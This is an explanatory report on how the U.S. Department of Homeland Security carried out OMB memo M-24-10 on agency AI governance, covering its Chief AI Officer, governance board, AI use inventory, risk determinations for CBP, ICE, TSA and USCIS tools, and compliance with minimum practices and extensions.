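# How the Department of Homeland Security carried out OMB memo M-24-10, and its AI Governance Board

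## What the memo required, and the board and plan DHS set up

On March 28, 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, set rules for those agencies' own use of artificial intelligence (AI). The memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is usually cited as M-24-10. It required each agency to put a senior official in charge of AI, publish a compliance plan, list its uses of AI, and apply minimum practices to any use that could affect people's rights or safety. An agency that could not apply those practices had to stop using the system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the memo adds that agency leaders could keep a system running if they justified why stopping would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

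The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had many AI uses of the kind that worried OMB. The memo presumed that AI affected rights or safety in whole fields, including law enforcement, travel and immigration, which make up most of DHS's work. Four of its agencies matter most here. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and the ports of entry, and uses AI to detect people in images from its surveillance towers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and detains people for immigration violations, and its investigative arm has tested open-source AI models on its cases. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers, in some places with face recognition. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for work permits, asylum and citizenship, and has tested generative AI for training its officers.

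The White House used TSA as one of its examples when the memo came out. Travelers would be able to refuse face recognition "without any delay or losing their place in line," according to the fact sheet quoted in FedScoop's *White House unveils AI governance policy focused on risks, transparency*.

### Where the memo came from and what it left out

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told OMB to write the guidance. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also directs OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI, and the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed two years later, adds to that authority. These laws mattered in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded the executive order on his first day back in office but the memo stayed in force, as Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* pointed out at the time. OMB replaced the memo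 that April with M-25-21.

OMB had published a draft on November 1, 2023 and received 208 written comments. It answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), released the same day as the final memo. Several of the answers are directly relevant to DHS.

One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency switch off a non-compliant system. OMB cited the two statutes and its older authority over federal information technology. Other commenters wanted penalties, such as making an agency's budget approval depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, noting that it has several ways of overseeing agencies. So the memo ordered agencies to stop using non-compliant AI but set no fixed consequence for those that didn't.

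Another commenter asked OMB to state that the memo protects everyone in the United States regardless of citizenship or immigration status. OMB refused, explaining that the memo regulates agencies and deliberately does not define its scope by the people their AI affects. That reasoning is fairly favorable to noncitizens, whom DHS often uses AI on, because it makes the agency responsible for testing a tool whoever the tool is used on.

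The OMB memo covers new and existing AI that an agency develops, buys or uses. It applies to the AI function itself, not to the whole computer system around it. It excludes basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for the agency. It also excludes AI that is a component of a "national security system," a category that federal law defines. Intelligence agencies are exempt from some of the memo's requirements, including the public inventory of AI uses.

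Commenters feared that agencies could exempt law enforcement and immigration tools from the memo by labeling them national security systems. OMB replied that Executive Order 14110 excluded national security systems from the memo and left them to a separate national security memorandum. It also said that the law limits the grounds for the label and that agencies should not apply it lightly. The first point settles the question of OMB's authority, but the second does less to address the commenters' worry because agencies still decide which systems get the label.

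DHS also has a domestically focused intelligence arm, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis. According to Just Security, the office has developed AI tools, including some for analyzing Americans' social media posts, and may be using them. Because the office belongs to the intelligence community, its AI falls under the October 2024 national security memorandum, which does not require public disclosure. DHS's publications under M-24-10 therefore would not include the office's tools.

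### The calendar

OMB set some of the deadlines as a number of days from March 28, 2024. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* gives the dates for the last quarter of the year.

| Deadline | What the agency had to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2024 (60 days) | Name a Chief AI Officer | Once, with notice to OMB of any change |
| May 27, 2024 (60 days) | Convene an AI Governance Board (24 large agencies only) | Full meetings at least twice a year |
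| September 24, 2024 (180 days) | Publish a compliance plan | Every two years until 2036 |
| October 15, 2024 | Ask OMB for extra time for any use that would miss the December deadline | Once |
| December 1, 2024 | Meet the minimum practices or stop the use, unless it has an extension or a waiver | Continuing |
| December 16, 2024 | Publish the 2024 inventory of AI uses | At least once a year |
| March 28, 2025 (365 days) | Publish an AI strategy (24 large agencies only) | Once |

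The Chief Financial Officers Act names the 24 large agencies, including DHS. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) gives the September date as September 27. But 180 days from March 28 is September 24, a Tuesday, which matches the weekday Biometric Update gives.

The tightest date in the table is probably October 15. To ask for an extension, a department had to know by then which of its AI uses fell under the rules and which of those would not comply by December. So DHS had about six and a half months to review and sort its AI uses, then another six or seven weeks to fix what it could.

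### The Chief AI Officer, and the policies DHS already had

M-24-10 gave the Chief AI Officer (CAIO) 21 duties, including advising the head of the agency, keeping the inventory, writing the compliance plan and running the program for managing AI risk. The officer could also waive particular safeguards for a particular use, and had to set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. At a large agency the job had to go to a senior executive, and one of its primary roles had to be AI specifically, "as opposed to data or IT issues in general." Agencies could give the job to someone who already had another one, such as the chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI.

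DHS had done this six months earlier. On September 14, 2023, DHS (2023) announced that Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas had appointed Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, as its first Chief AI Officer, and that Hysen would keep his existing post. The memo required agencies that already had a CAIO to consider whether to give that person more authority or appoint someone new. DHS kept Hysen, and MeriTalk's *Meet the Expanded Roster of Federal Agency CAIOs* lists him as its CAIO. Axios' *Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (2024) quotes an OMB spokesperson as saying that all 24 large agencies had named an officer by the week of the deadline.

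CAIOs normally held a second post. Wang and colleagues looked for CAIOs at 266 agencies, found 80 whom the agencies had publicly named, and counted 89 percent of them as having another major job. They question whether such officers can give AI governance enough priority. Some commenters on the draft memo wanted dual posts to be temporary, and some wanted CAIOs at law enforcement agencies to have expertise in civil rights. OMB required neither. At DHS, the person who judged whether a system was safe enough to keep also ran the department's information technology. Those roles conflict, though holding both also gave that person some power over the systems.

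The September 2023 announcement came with two policies, so DHS already had something to build on when OMB issued the memo in March 2024. A task force that Mayorkas created in April 2023 wrote both policies.

Policy Statement 139-06 covers buying and using AI across the department. It bars DHS from building AI systems that make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, gender, nationality and similar traits. It also commits the department to following Executive Order 13960, President Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, which introduced the requirement for an annual public inventory.

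Directive 026-11 is narrower and stricter. It requires every use of face recognition to be tested for bias, lets U.S. citizens opt out of specific uses outside law enforcement, and forbids officers to use a face match as the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. New uses must go through the department's privacy, civil rights and information technology offices. MeriTalk reported that, in the same week as the directive, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, criticized DHS and the Justice Department for using face recognition from 2019 to 2022 without requiring proper staff training.

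DHS then issued a policy on its staff's use of commercial generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Hysen told FedScoop that DHS had drawn on the executive order and OMB's draft memo in writing it. The policy is dated October 24, 2023, six days before Biden signed the order and eight days before OMB published the draft, so DHS was presumably working from unpublished versions.

Hysen (2024) later said in *AI at DHS* that where DHS's own policies and M-24-10 differed, the department "met the higher standard."

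### The AI Governance Board

OMB left smaller agencies fairly free to coordinate their AI work as they liked. The 24 large ones had to have an AI Governance Board, and the OMB memo fixed its form. The Deputy Secretary, a department's second-ranking official, chairs it. The CAIO is vice-chair. Neither role should go to anyone else, and the full board, Deputy Secretary included, has to meet at least twice a year. (MeriTalk's roster of CAIOs has the boards meeting quarterly, but the memo's text reads "semi-annual.")

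The membership rule is long. A board needs senior officials responsible for at least these fields:

- information technology, cybersecurity, data and statistics
- privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, equity, and legal matters
- human capital, procurement, budget and agency management
- customer experience and program evaluation

The board also needed officials from the program offices that use AI, which at DHS would include CBP and ICE. OMB asked agencies to consider inviting their inspector general's office and encouraged them to consult outside experts. An agency could use an existing committee as its board if the committee met the rules on chairing, meetings and membership.

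The board's chair must be the Deputy Secretary, apparently because that official can overrule the head of a border agency that wants to use a particular tool, while a chief information officer can only object.

It is hard to tell how closely the DHS board followed this design. Hysen's post of December 16, 2024, DHS's own account of the year's work, credits the board with one important decision but names no chair or members. It also gives no meeting dates, so it does not show whether the full board met twice that year. If DHS followed OMB's rule, the chair would have been Kristie Canegallo, whom the Wikipedia article *Kristie Canegallo* lists as acting Deputy Secretary from July 2023 to January 2025. A trade-press article, *DHS Chief of Staff Kristie Canegallo Appointed Acting Deputy Secretary* (Cooper, 2024), is dated June 13, 2024, which conflicts with the July 2023 start. Either way, Canegallo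 held the post through the second half of 2024, when most of the compliance work was due.

Hysen reports that in "early 2024" the board directed DHS to disclose as many of its AI uses as possible, even where it had to withhold some details. This went further than OMB required, since M-24-10 allowed agencies to leave sensitive uses off the public list and report only totals for them. DHS reviewed the sensitive uses it had previously withheld and, according to Hysen, found that it could disclose at least some information about every use the memo covered, so it did not need to report totals.

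The date is a little odd, though. OMB issued the memo on March 28 and gave agencies until May 27 to convene their boards. On the day of the launch, MeriTalk reported that four departments already had boards (Defense, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, and State), and its list did not include DHS.

There are three possible explanations. "Early 2024" may loosely mean April or May. Or DHS may have had a working board that OMB did not count because it predated the launch; the draft memo had already described the boards, with CAIOs as their vice-chairs, in November 2023. Or Hysen may have used the board's later name for an older group. HSToday describes an AI Policy Working Group that Hysen was to set up with five other senior officials, including the heads of procurement, privacy, and civil rights and civil liberties. The April-or-May reading needs the fewest extra assumptions.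 If it is right, the disclosure order was among the first things the board did.

This board is also easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) set up that board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It could have up to 35 members, plus the Secretary as chair. Its role was purely advisory, and it had no say over DHS's own systems.

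### The compliance plan

According to Just Security, DHS released its compliance plan in September 2024, so it was at most six days late and quite possibly on time. All 24 large agencies eventually published one. Wang and colleagues count 19 as on time and the other five as at most a few weeks late. This was a big improvement on an earlier round of AI plans under a 2019 executive order, when only 5 of 40 agencies published anything. Of the 42 plans Wang and colleagues examined, 37 mentioned an internal body for governing AI.

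The AI in Government Act requires agencies to make their plans public. Some commenters had asked OMB to require each plan to name the officer responsible for each of its elements. OMB declined, on the grounds that the CAIO was already responsible for the plan and that a fixed list of names would soon go out of date. Readers therefore could not rely on DHS's plan to find out who had to do what, and by when.

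FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reports that the DHS plan adopted a "default to open" approach to AI code and software and promised to announce which uses the department deemed to affect rights or safety. OMB had already ordered most of this. M-24-10 required agencies to share their custom-built AI code, with some exceptions, and to mark the rights- and safety-impacting entries in their inventories from 2024 on. The plan is therefore better evidence that DHS understood its instructions than that it meant to exceed them. The board's order to list as many uses as possible went further on disclosure.

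Biometric Update reports that DHS planned to build its AI strategy on an existing AI roadmap. It also reports that DHS counted its task force, face recognition policy and generative AI policy, all from 2023, as steps toward removing barriers to responsible AI use.

The same article attributes more to the plan, including advice on buying biometric systems and a long list of uses presumed to be rights-impacting. Those passages match the wording of the OMB memo, which addressed them to every federal agency. The list includes catching students who cheat, screening tenants and underwriting mortgages, all of which are outside DHS's work. It also includes face matching, social media monitoring and immigration risk scores, and DHS had to decide whether the presumption held for each of its uses in those areas.

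## Deciding which AI uses the rules cover

M-24-10 left DHS to decide whether each tool was AI, whether DHS used it for a purpose that OMB presumed to affect rights or safety, and whether its output served as a "principal basis" for a decision. The list of purposes set only the starting assumption. A tool came under the minimum practices if it fit OMB's definitions, whether or not its purpose was on the list.

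### Is it AI?

OMB took its broad definition of AI from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. It includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve with data, and any software that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or planning. OMB added that no system is too simple to count, and that a system counts with or without human oversight. But it excluded robotic process automation and other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules." Some commenters on the draft wanted the definition to name automated decision-making systems. OMB declined because such systems don't always use AI.

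Hysen left an important ICE tool, the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), out of the AI inventory because of the exclusion for rules-only systems. After ICE arrests someone for an immigration violation, the RCA uses the person's record, including community ties, criminal history and special vulnerabilities, to assess how dangerous the person is to the public and how likely they are to flee. It then generates a recommendation for certain detention decisions. An ICE officer makes the decision, and a supervisor reviews it. ICE staff and contractors used to do the same assessment on paper forms. Hysen found that the software only automates ICE's existing rules and does not learn from data, so he concluded that it was not AI.

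Hysen was probably right that the memo's wording excluded the RCA. The Advocates for Human Rights' *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication*, however, had listed it among DHS's AI tools. The paper also mentions lawsuits alleging that ICE secretly modified the RCA to increase detention and deportation. If true, that allegation fits Hysen's description of a rules-only system fairly well, since people can change such a system by rewriting its rules. OMB sorted tools by technique before looking at what they did, with the awkward result that a program that recommends whether to detain someone fell outside the memo. Hysen notes that DHS's ordinary privacy, civil rights and technology oversight still applied to it.

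### The presumed categories

An appendix to the memo lists 14 purposes that OMB presumed to affect safety and 14 that it presumed to affect rights. These are the ones that matter most to DHS:

| Field | Purposes on OMB's lists | Presumed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Identifying suspects; assessing the risk a person poses; reading license plates to track cars; monitoring social media; tracking people's physical location | Rights |
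| Immigration | Assessing risk in immigration, asylum or detention cases; deciding access to the border or to immigration services through biometrics or online monitoring; forecasting migration | Rights |
| Biometrics | Matching faces, irises or fingerprints in law enforcement; picking one person out of many in public places | Rights |
| Translation | Interpreting live, with no competent interpreter present, where the conversation directly informs an agency decision | Rights |
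| Security | Detecting dangerous weapons or a violent act; controlling access to government facilities | Safety |

The presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. The draft memo had said "meaningfully influence," according to the Security Industry Association's *What Security Companies Need to Know About the New OMB Guidance* (2024), so OMB raised the threshold in the final version. The association also notes that OMB added weapons detection, biometric identification and live translation to the final lists.

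Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list, and others wanted tiers of risk like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both, arguing that nobody could list every risky use across the government and that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. Because context matters, OMB also let an agency show that a listed use is harmless in its own setting.

### The "principal basis" test

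OMB defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific individual or entity. The decision or action must also have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on that individual's or entity's civil rights, liberties or privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical government services. The definition of safety-impacting AI is looser, covering AI whose output produces an action directly or is a principal basis for a decision, and requiring only the *potential* to significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

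Both definitions were wider in the November 2023 draft, OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023). Rights-impacting AI needed to be only "a basis" for a decision, and effects on a community counted as well as effects on an individual. The safety definition had no "basis" test. OMB explained that some commenters thought the definitions could cover innocuous uses, and that it had adjusted the language to clarify their scope. The privacy group EPIC objected on the day the final memo came out. Its *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) called for the rules to cover more than systems that serve as the principal basis for a decision.

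OMB never explained how much weight a factor must carry to count as a "principal basis" for a decision. Just Security argues that "*a* principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. That is the natural reading, since a decision can have several principal bases, but it still gives officials a lot of discretion over which AI uses the rules cover.

The wording also meant that a tool could fall under the presumption without meeting the definitions. A tool that could "significantly influence" an outcome was on the list, even if it wasn't a principal basis for any decision. DHS took some of its tools off the list on these grounds.

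### How DHS made its determinations

Only the CAIO could rebut the presumption, and OMB barred CAIOs from delegating that decision. Each determination required a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context, though one determination could cover a group of closely related tools if their risk profiles were substantially identical. The CAIO had to report each determination to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and supporting evidence. The CAIO also had to reassess a tool if its use changed significantly. By December 1, 2024, and each year after, the agency had to certify that its determinations were still valid. It also had to publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed.

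OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), issued in August, required a separate form for each active determination and a public list on the agency's website. It repeated the memo's requirement to publish justifications for waivers but omitted the same requirement for determinations. The omission mattered later, when DHS downgraded one CBP use without giving any reason, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

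Inside DHS, Hysen describes a review in three stages:

1. In each DHS agency or office, the senior official responsible for AI went through every use with lawyers and subject matter experts and made an initial finding.
2. The offices of the Chief Information Officer, the Chief Privacy Officer, and the Officer for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties reviewed those findings.
3. Hysen, as CAIO, made the final decision.

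This process let the privacy and civil rights offices review every finding, which OMB's general instruction to coordinate with "other relevant officials" did not guarantee. But CBP and ICE each made the first judgment about their own tools. Because Hysen was also the chief information officer, his own office was one of the three reviewers in the second stage. Hysen doesn't report how often the reviewers disagreed with an agency, so it's hard to know how much their review changed the findings.

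### The December 2024 inventory

DHS published its inventory on December 16, 2024. It listed 158 active uses, compared with 67 total uses in 2023. Much of that growth probably came from better counting, because DHS searched for uses it had missed and OMB now required agencies to disclose more of them. DHS also lowered the count by merging near-duplicates and separating out old entries that had never been more than ideas.

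Hysen classed 39 uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. DHS had deployed 29 of them, 14 of which involved face recognition or face capture, and had not yet deployed the other 10. Another 27 uses fell in OMB's presumed categories but, in Hysen's judgment, met neither definition. The minimum practices therefore did not apply to about two in five of the 66 candidate uses.

New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) reports the same drop as a percentage of DHS's uses, from 33 to 20 percent. Those percentages match 66 and 39 out of the 198 entries that New America counted, a total that seems to include inactive uses. The average at other agencies was 13 percent. DHS's higher figure is weak evidence of strictness because so much of its work is in the fields on OMB's lists.

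The questions and answers in DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024), published the same day, list 40 rights- or safety-impacting uses as of December 1, 28 of them deployed and 12 not. Hysen explains in an end note that one undeployed use had since moved into retirement and that DHS had "identified another deployed use case." Removing one use and adding another would leave the total at 40, but Hysen reports 39. The two totals are consistent if the additional deployed use was already among the 12 that DHS had listed as undeployed.

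The questions and answers also put the number of determinations at 24, while Hysen puts it at 27. The lower number may be another December 1 figure, but neither page explains the difference.

### Two uses that dropped out

USCIS's photo validation tool is the easy case. It checks whether the photo an applicant uploads with an online application for work authorization is good enough to print on the card. If it finds a problem, it alerts the applicant, who can send another photo or ignore the alert. The tool was on OMB's list because it involves access to immigration services through biometrics. But DHS explains that USCIS's decision on the application doesn't depend on the tool, so it can't be a principal basis for any decision.

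CBP's surveillance towers are harder to classify. They use several kinds of sensors along the border to detect people, animals and vehicles, and the AI distinguishes humans from objects with a similar shape. The towers were on the list because they monitor physical location for law enforcement. Hysen determined that they were not rights- or safety-impacting because CBP agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act. He said he would change his mind if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if alerts sent agents out with no human review.

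### Does human review take a tool out?

Excluding the towers is hard to reconcile with the treatment of ICE's Hurricane Score, which estimates the risk that a noncitizen released under ICE monitoring will fail to comply with the program. ICE officers make the decisions and are trained to treat the score as one input among many. Hysen nevertheless classed it as rights-impacting because it is "one (of many) factors that inform officers' law enforcement and immigration decisions." A tower alert seems to be such a factor too. Babel, a CBP tool that gathers social media posts about people officers have already singled out, also counted as covered, even though CBP reviews what it finds. If human review were enough to exclude a tool, neither the Hurricane Score nor Babel should have been covered.

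Most of this would make sense if DHS was separating AI outputs that staff can quickly check from those they can't. The Hurricane Score predicts how a particular person will behave, which an officer can't quickly check, whereas a tower alert means only that the shape in the picture is probably a human, which an agent can check by looking. Hysen's remark about smuggling groups suggests that he had something like this distinction in mind. It is a sensible one, but it isn't in the memo, and DHS never set it out as a rule.

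The distinction doesn't explain how DHS classified its translation tools, either. DHS counted CBP Translate as covered by the rules, though officers use it only for informal conversations. It did not count a real-time translation tool that ICE was developing, apparently in part because ICE would not use it alone for material vital to someone's rights, according to Just Security. The only reason for the difference may be that different agencies made the initial findings.

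Just Security complains more broadly that DHS seems to have excluded many tools from the rules simply because a human looks at the output. Its examples include ICE tools that translate and extract information from phones and email, which can be used in an investigation or prosecution. It points out that people tend to defer to automated outputs, and New America cites research suggesting that AI heavily sways the person making the final decision. OMB knew about this problem, since its memo defines "automation bias."

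Deference is a serious worry for the phone tools, since an officer who relies on a translation may be unable to read the original. It is a weaker objection to the towers, where the agent can see the picture. Froude (2026) makes a better argument about the towers in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, responding to DHS's more recent justification that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item." Froude argues that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go and are therefore a principal basis for sending them.

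That goes a bit too far. The alert prompts an agent to look at an image, and the agent sends a patrol after seeing people in it. If every reason for looking counted as a principal basis, a plain motion detector would count too, and OMB's change from "a basis" would have achieved very little. Still, a decision can have more than one principal basis, and the definition doesn't rule out an alert. Hysen's reading of how the definition applies to the towers is defensible, but the memo didn't require it.

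The memo's other provisions on human review are a bigger problem for DHS. OMB counted the risks of AI even where it "merely informs" a decision or humans oversee it. It also included human oversight and training against automation bias in the minimum practices for covered AI. An agency that excludes a tool because humans review its output no longer has to show that the review works.

Citing public interest, Hysen directed CBP to meet the minimum practices for the towers anyway by February 1, 2025, twelve days after the change of administration. But because the towers were officially outside the rules, M-24-10 would not have required CBP to switch them off if it missed that date.

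## Meeting the minimum practices, or getting an extension or a waiver

DHS had to apply nine minimum practices to every use that Hysen classed as rights- or safety-impacting, and six more to the rights-impacting ones. It had until December 1, 2024 to bring tools already in use into compliance. A new tool had to comply before DHS deployed it, so the 10 undeployed uses in the December inventory did not have to comply yet. OMB exempted AI that an agency was only evaluating before a purchase or running to carry out the required tests.

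### The nine practices for all covered AI

OMB told agencies to document how they carried out each practice and be ready to report on it, but it mostly didn't specify what would count as proof. The last column below lists records that could reasonably serve as evidence.

| Practice | What the agency had to do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Record the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data quality | A dated assessment with measurable benefits and the origin of the data |
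| Real-world testing | Test the AI in conditions close to those of actual use | Error rates from the setting where staff use the tool |
| Independent evaluation | Have an office that did not help develop the AI review the assessment and test results | That office's signed review |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for declining performance and changing effects on rights and safety | Performance records over time |
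| Periodic review | Reassess the risks at least yearly and after major changes, with a new real-world test | Yearly reviews with new results |
| Mitigation | Reduce new risks, or stop using the AI if they remain too high | A log of problems and fixes |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and resist automation bias | Course material for that tool, and attendance records |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not make alone, and add a fail-safe where nobody can step in immediately | A written list of those decisions, and cases where staff overruled the AI |
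| Public notice | Describe the AI plainly in the inventory and tell people who interact with it | The public entry, and signs or notices where people meet the AI |

The agency was not supposed to use an AI tool if the impact assessment showed that its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks.

OMB also set requirements for cases where vendors kept details of their products secret. If an agency could not get the training data after a reasonable effort, it had to obtain a sufficient description of the data from the vendor. If it had no access to the code or model, it still had to test the product, for instance by submitting queries and observing the answers.

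### The six added for rights-impacting AI

| Practice | What the agency had to do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination assessment | Document data on protected traits and possible proxies for them, test for performance gaps between groups, and reduce harmful ones | Results for each group, and a record of any fix |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities and use their feedback | Comments on that particular tool, and what the agency changed |
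| Discrimination monitoring | Keep checking for discrimination during use | Repeated results for each group |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Tell people when use of the AI leads to a decision against them, and how to contact the agency | Copies of the notices |
| Human appeal | Let people contest the AI's effect on them before a human | The number of appeals and their outcomes |
| Opt-out | Offer a convenient human alternative | Visible signs, and counts of people who opted out |

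Several of these practices had large exceptions. Agencies had to offer people an appeal or an opt-out only "where practicable" and consistent with law and government-wide guidance. They did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely for criminal investigations or for detecting fraud or cyberattacks. If an appeal was impossible, the agency had to set up some other form of human oversight.

A tool could therefore formally comply even if the people it affected had no way to contest it. New America found that none of the uses in DHS's 2024 inventory had an appeal mechanism, and that most opt-outs were at airports and checkpoints. OMB required opt-outs to be prominent and readily available, but a bipartisan group of senators complained in 2024 that opting out of TSA's face recognition was "confusing and intimidating."

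DHS also published little evidence of consultation. Hysen writes that the department's "ongoing dialogue with civil society helps meet this requirement." His examples include a July 2024 meeting between civil rights groups and Mayorkas, and an October visit to the Maryland site where DHS tests face recognition. He also cites Mayorkas's appointment of civil rights leaders to the AI Safety and Security Board, which had no say over DHS's own systems. The site visit did concern a particular technology, but Hysen doesn't identify any tool that DHS changed because of what these groups told it.

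### Stopping, extending or waiving

An agency that couldn't meet the practices in time had three options.

DHS could stop using an AI system until it met the minimum practices. Tech Policy Press reports that DHS had shut down several AI programs by the end of 2024, including Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for fraud in asylum applications, and a model that predicted approvals of Form I-539. It is not clear that the memo prompted either shutdown.

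An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI. The request had to explain why the agency could not comply by December, describe its interim safeguards, and set out a plan for meeting every practice. OMB would not renew extensions.

The CAIO could also waive one or more practices for a particular use. To do so, the CAIO had to find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The rules on delegation and reporting were the same as for determinations. The CAIO could waive the opt-out requirement under a separate, easier standard, by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or that offering one would impose undue hardship on the agency.

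Waivers gave agencies more leeway than extensions because they did not need OMB's approval in advance and had no fixed end date, though the agency had to certify each year that they were still valid. Hysen reports issuing none for deployed uses. That is to DHS's credit, but it also means DHS was asserting that 24 deployed uses met every practice that applied to them.

### The 29 deployed uses

| Route | Deployed uses on December 16, 2024 |
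|---|---|
| Face recognition or face capture, re-reviewed under existing approvals | 14 |
| Cleared by a new department-wide review | 10 |
| Extended by OMB to December 1, 2025 | 5 |
| Waived | 0 |

Of the 28 deployed uses DHS counted on December 1, 23 complied with the minimum practices and five had extensions. DHS later identified another use, which complied by December 16. If that use was already running on December 1, DHS missed it in its count for the deadline.

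DHS had already approved the 14 face recognition and face capture uses under Directive 026-11. Hysen's office re-reviewed those approvals against M-24-10 and concluded that the directive's requirements "largely exceed" the memo's. The directive does go further in one respect, since it bans relying solely on a face match and the memo does not. DHS's Science and Technology Directorate oversees the testing, using international standards and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Where feasible, it breaks the results down by gender, age and skin tone.

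The directive is weaker than the memo in two other respects. DHS says it tests face recognition before use and then at least every three years, whereas OMB wanted a new real-world test at least once a year. The directive also offers its opt-out to U.S. citizens, while the memo offers one to "individuals" without mentioning citizenship. DHS may have filled these gaps when it re-reviewed the approvals, but it didn't publish the reviews.

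Subject matter experts, technical experts and DHS's oversight offices reviewed the next 10 uses, and then Hysen approved each one. The public record of the results is uneven. Just Security found the same boilerplate in the entry for every covered CBP use without an extension. Those uses make up about a third of all DHS's deployed covered uses. The boilerplate states that CBP had identified and mitigated the risks, and that information about them "may be law enforcement sensitive."

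Just Security is particularly skeptical about the secrecy around CBP One, an app that people used to seek asylum appointments at the border. Critics had complained that the app failed to recognize darker-skinned migrants. It's hard to see why the whole risk section had to be secret, since DHS had published extensive details about the app's AI in a privacy assessment only months earlier. USCIS disclosed more about ARGOS, which helps analysts look for fraud by employers, but described its safeguards in terms such as "statistical precision deviation monitoring," from which an outsider can learn very little.

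New America reports that DHS left the questions about adverse impact, disparities between groups and appeals unanswered in 90 percent of its 198 entries. The minimum practices didn't apply to most of those entries, but only about 20 of the 198 have answers, fewer than the 24 deployed uses that DHS counted as compliant. Some of the 24 may have affected only safety, in which case the added practices on discrimination and appeals didn't apply.

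DHS relied on extensions much less than other agencies, needing them for five of its 29 deployed uses. MeriTalk reports that 206 of the 227 covered uses in the government-wide inventory received one. Those totals can't fully include DHS, because they leave only 21 uses without an extension and DHS alone had 34. Even so, other agencies seem to have needed extra time for most of their covered AI. Either DHS was better prepared, which its 2023 policies make plausible, or it was readier to call a use compliant. The published entries don't contain enough information to tell which.

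### The five extended uses

Four of the extended uses belonged to CBP and one to ICE:

- **CBP Translate** is the translation tool for informal conversations. CBP does not use it for formal interviews or proceedings.
- **Babel** searches other public sources as well as social media.
- **Fivecast ONYX** does similar searches. According to Just Security, it also analyzes the strength of connections between people and produces risk assessments.
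- **Passive Body Scanner** looks for objects hidden on pedestrians at CBP facilities. If it detects a possible safety threat, officers pat the person down. If it detects possible contraband, they consider whether to do so.
- **Video Analysis Tool** finds faces in video evidence and crops them. Investigators at Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's investigative arm, can then compare the faces with federal databases. DHS states that it does not use the tool for immigration enforcement.

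Hysen's arithmetic leaves the Video Analysis Tool out of the 14 face recognition and face capture uses, even though the tool captures faces. He doesn't explain why.

Hysen writes that DHS would use the extra time to ask vendors where the data and training came from, how accurate the models were, and how their performance was monitored. These are basic facts about a product. A body scanner's error rate, for example, affects how many people officers search needlessly. OMB's rules allowed DHS to measure accuracy itself by testing from the outside, so the lack of vendor information explains missing documentation better than it explains missing accuracy figures.

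Hysen called the extensions "short," but each ran for the full year that OMB allowed. He expected DHS to finish much sooner. According to Just Security, the inventory gave an end date of November 30, 2025 for each use and noted missing documentation for two. DHS did not publish the justifications, interim safeguards or plans that its requests had to contain. The omission matters most for Fivecast ONYX because DHS intended to drop it in 2025 for budget reasons. A plan to bring it into compliance would have had little point, and DHS could have stopped using it in December 2024.

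Little is recorded about what happened to the five uses after that. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, before any of the extensions ran out, and the new deadline for the minimum practices was April 3, 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), which covers the inventory DHS published that January, does not mention any of the five. FedScoop later named four uses that DHS had retired between January and July 2026, none of them among the five.

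CBP Translate is probably the same product as CBP Translator, which GovCIO Media describes as a tool, developed with Google, that lets agents communicate in more than 100 languages at ports of entry. The description doesn't show whether CBP ever got the missing information. Neither FedScoop report shows whether DHS completed the practices for Babel, the Passive Body Scanner or the Video Analysis Tool, and neither confirms that CBP dropped Fivecast ONYX as planned.

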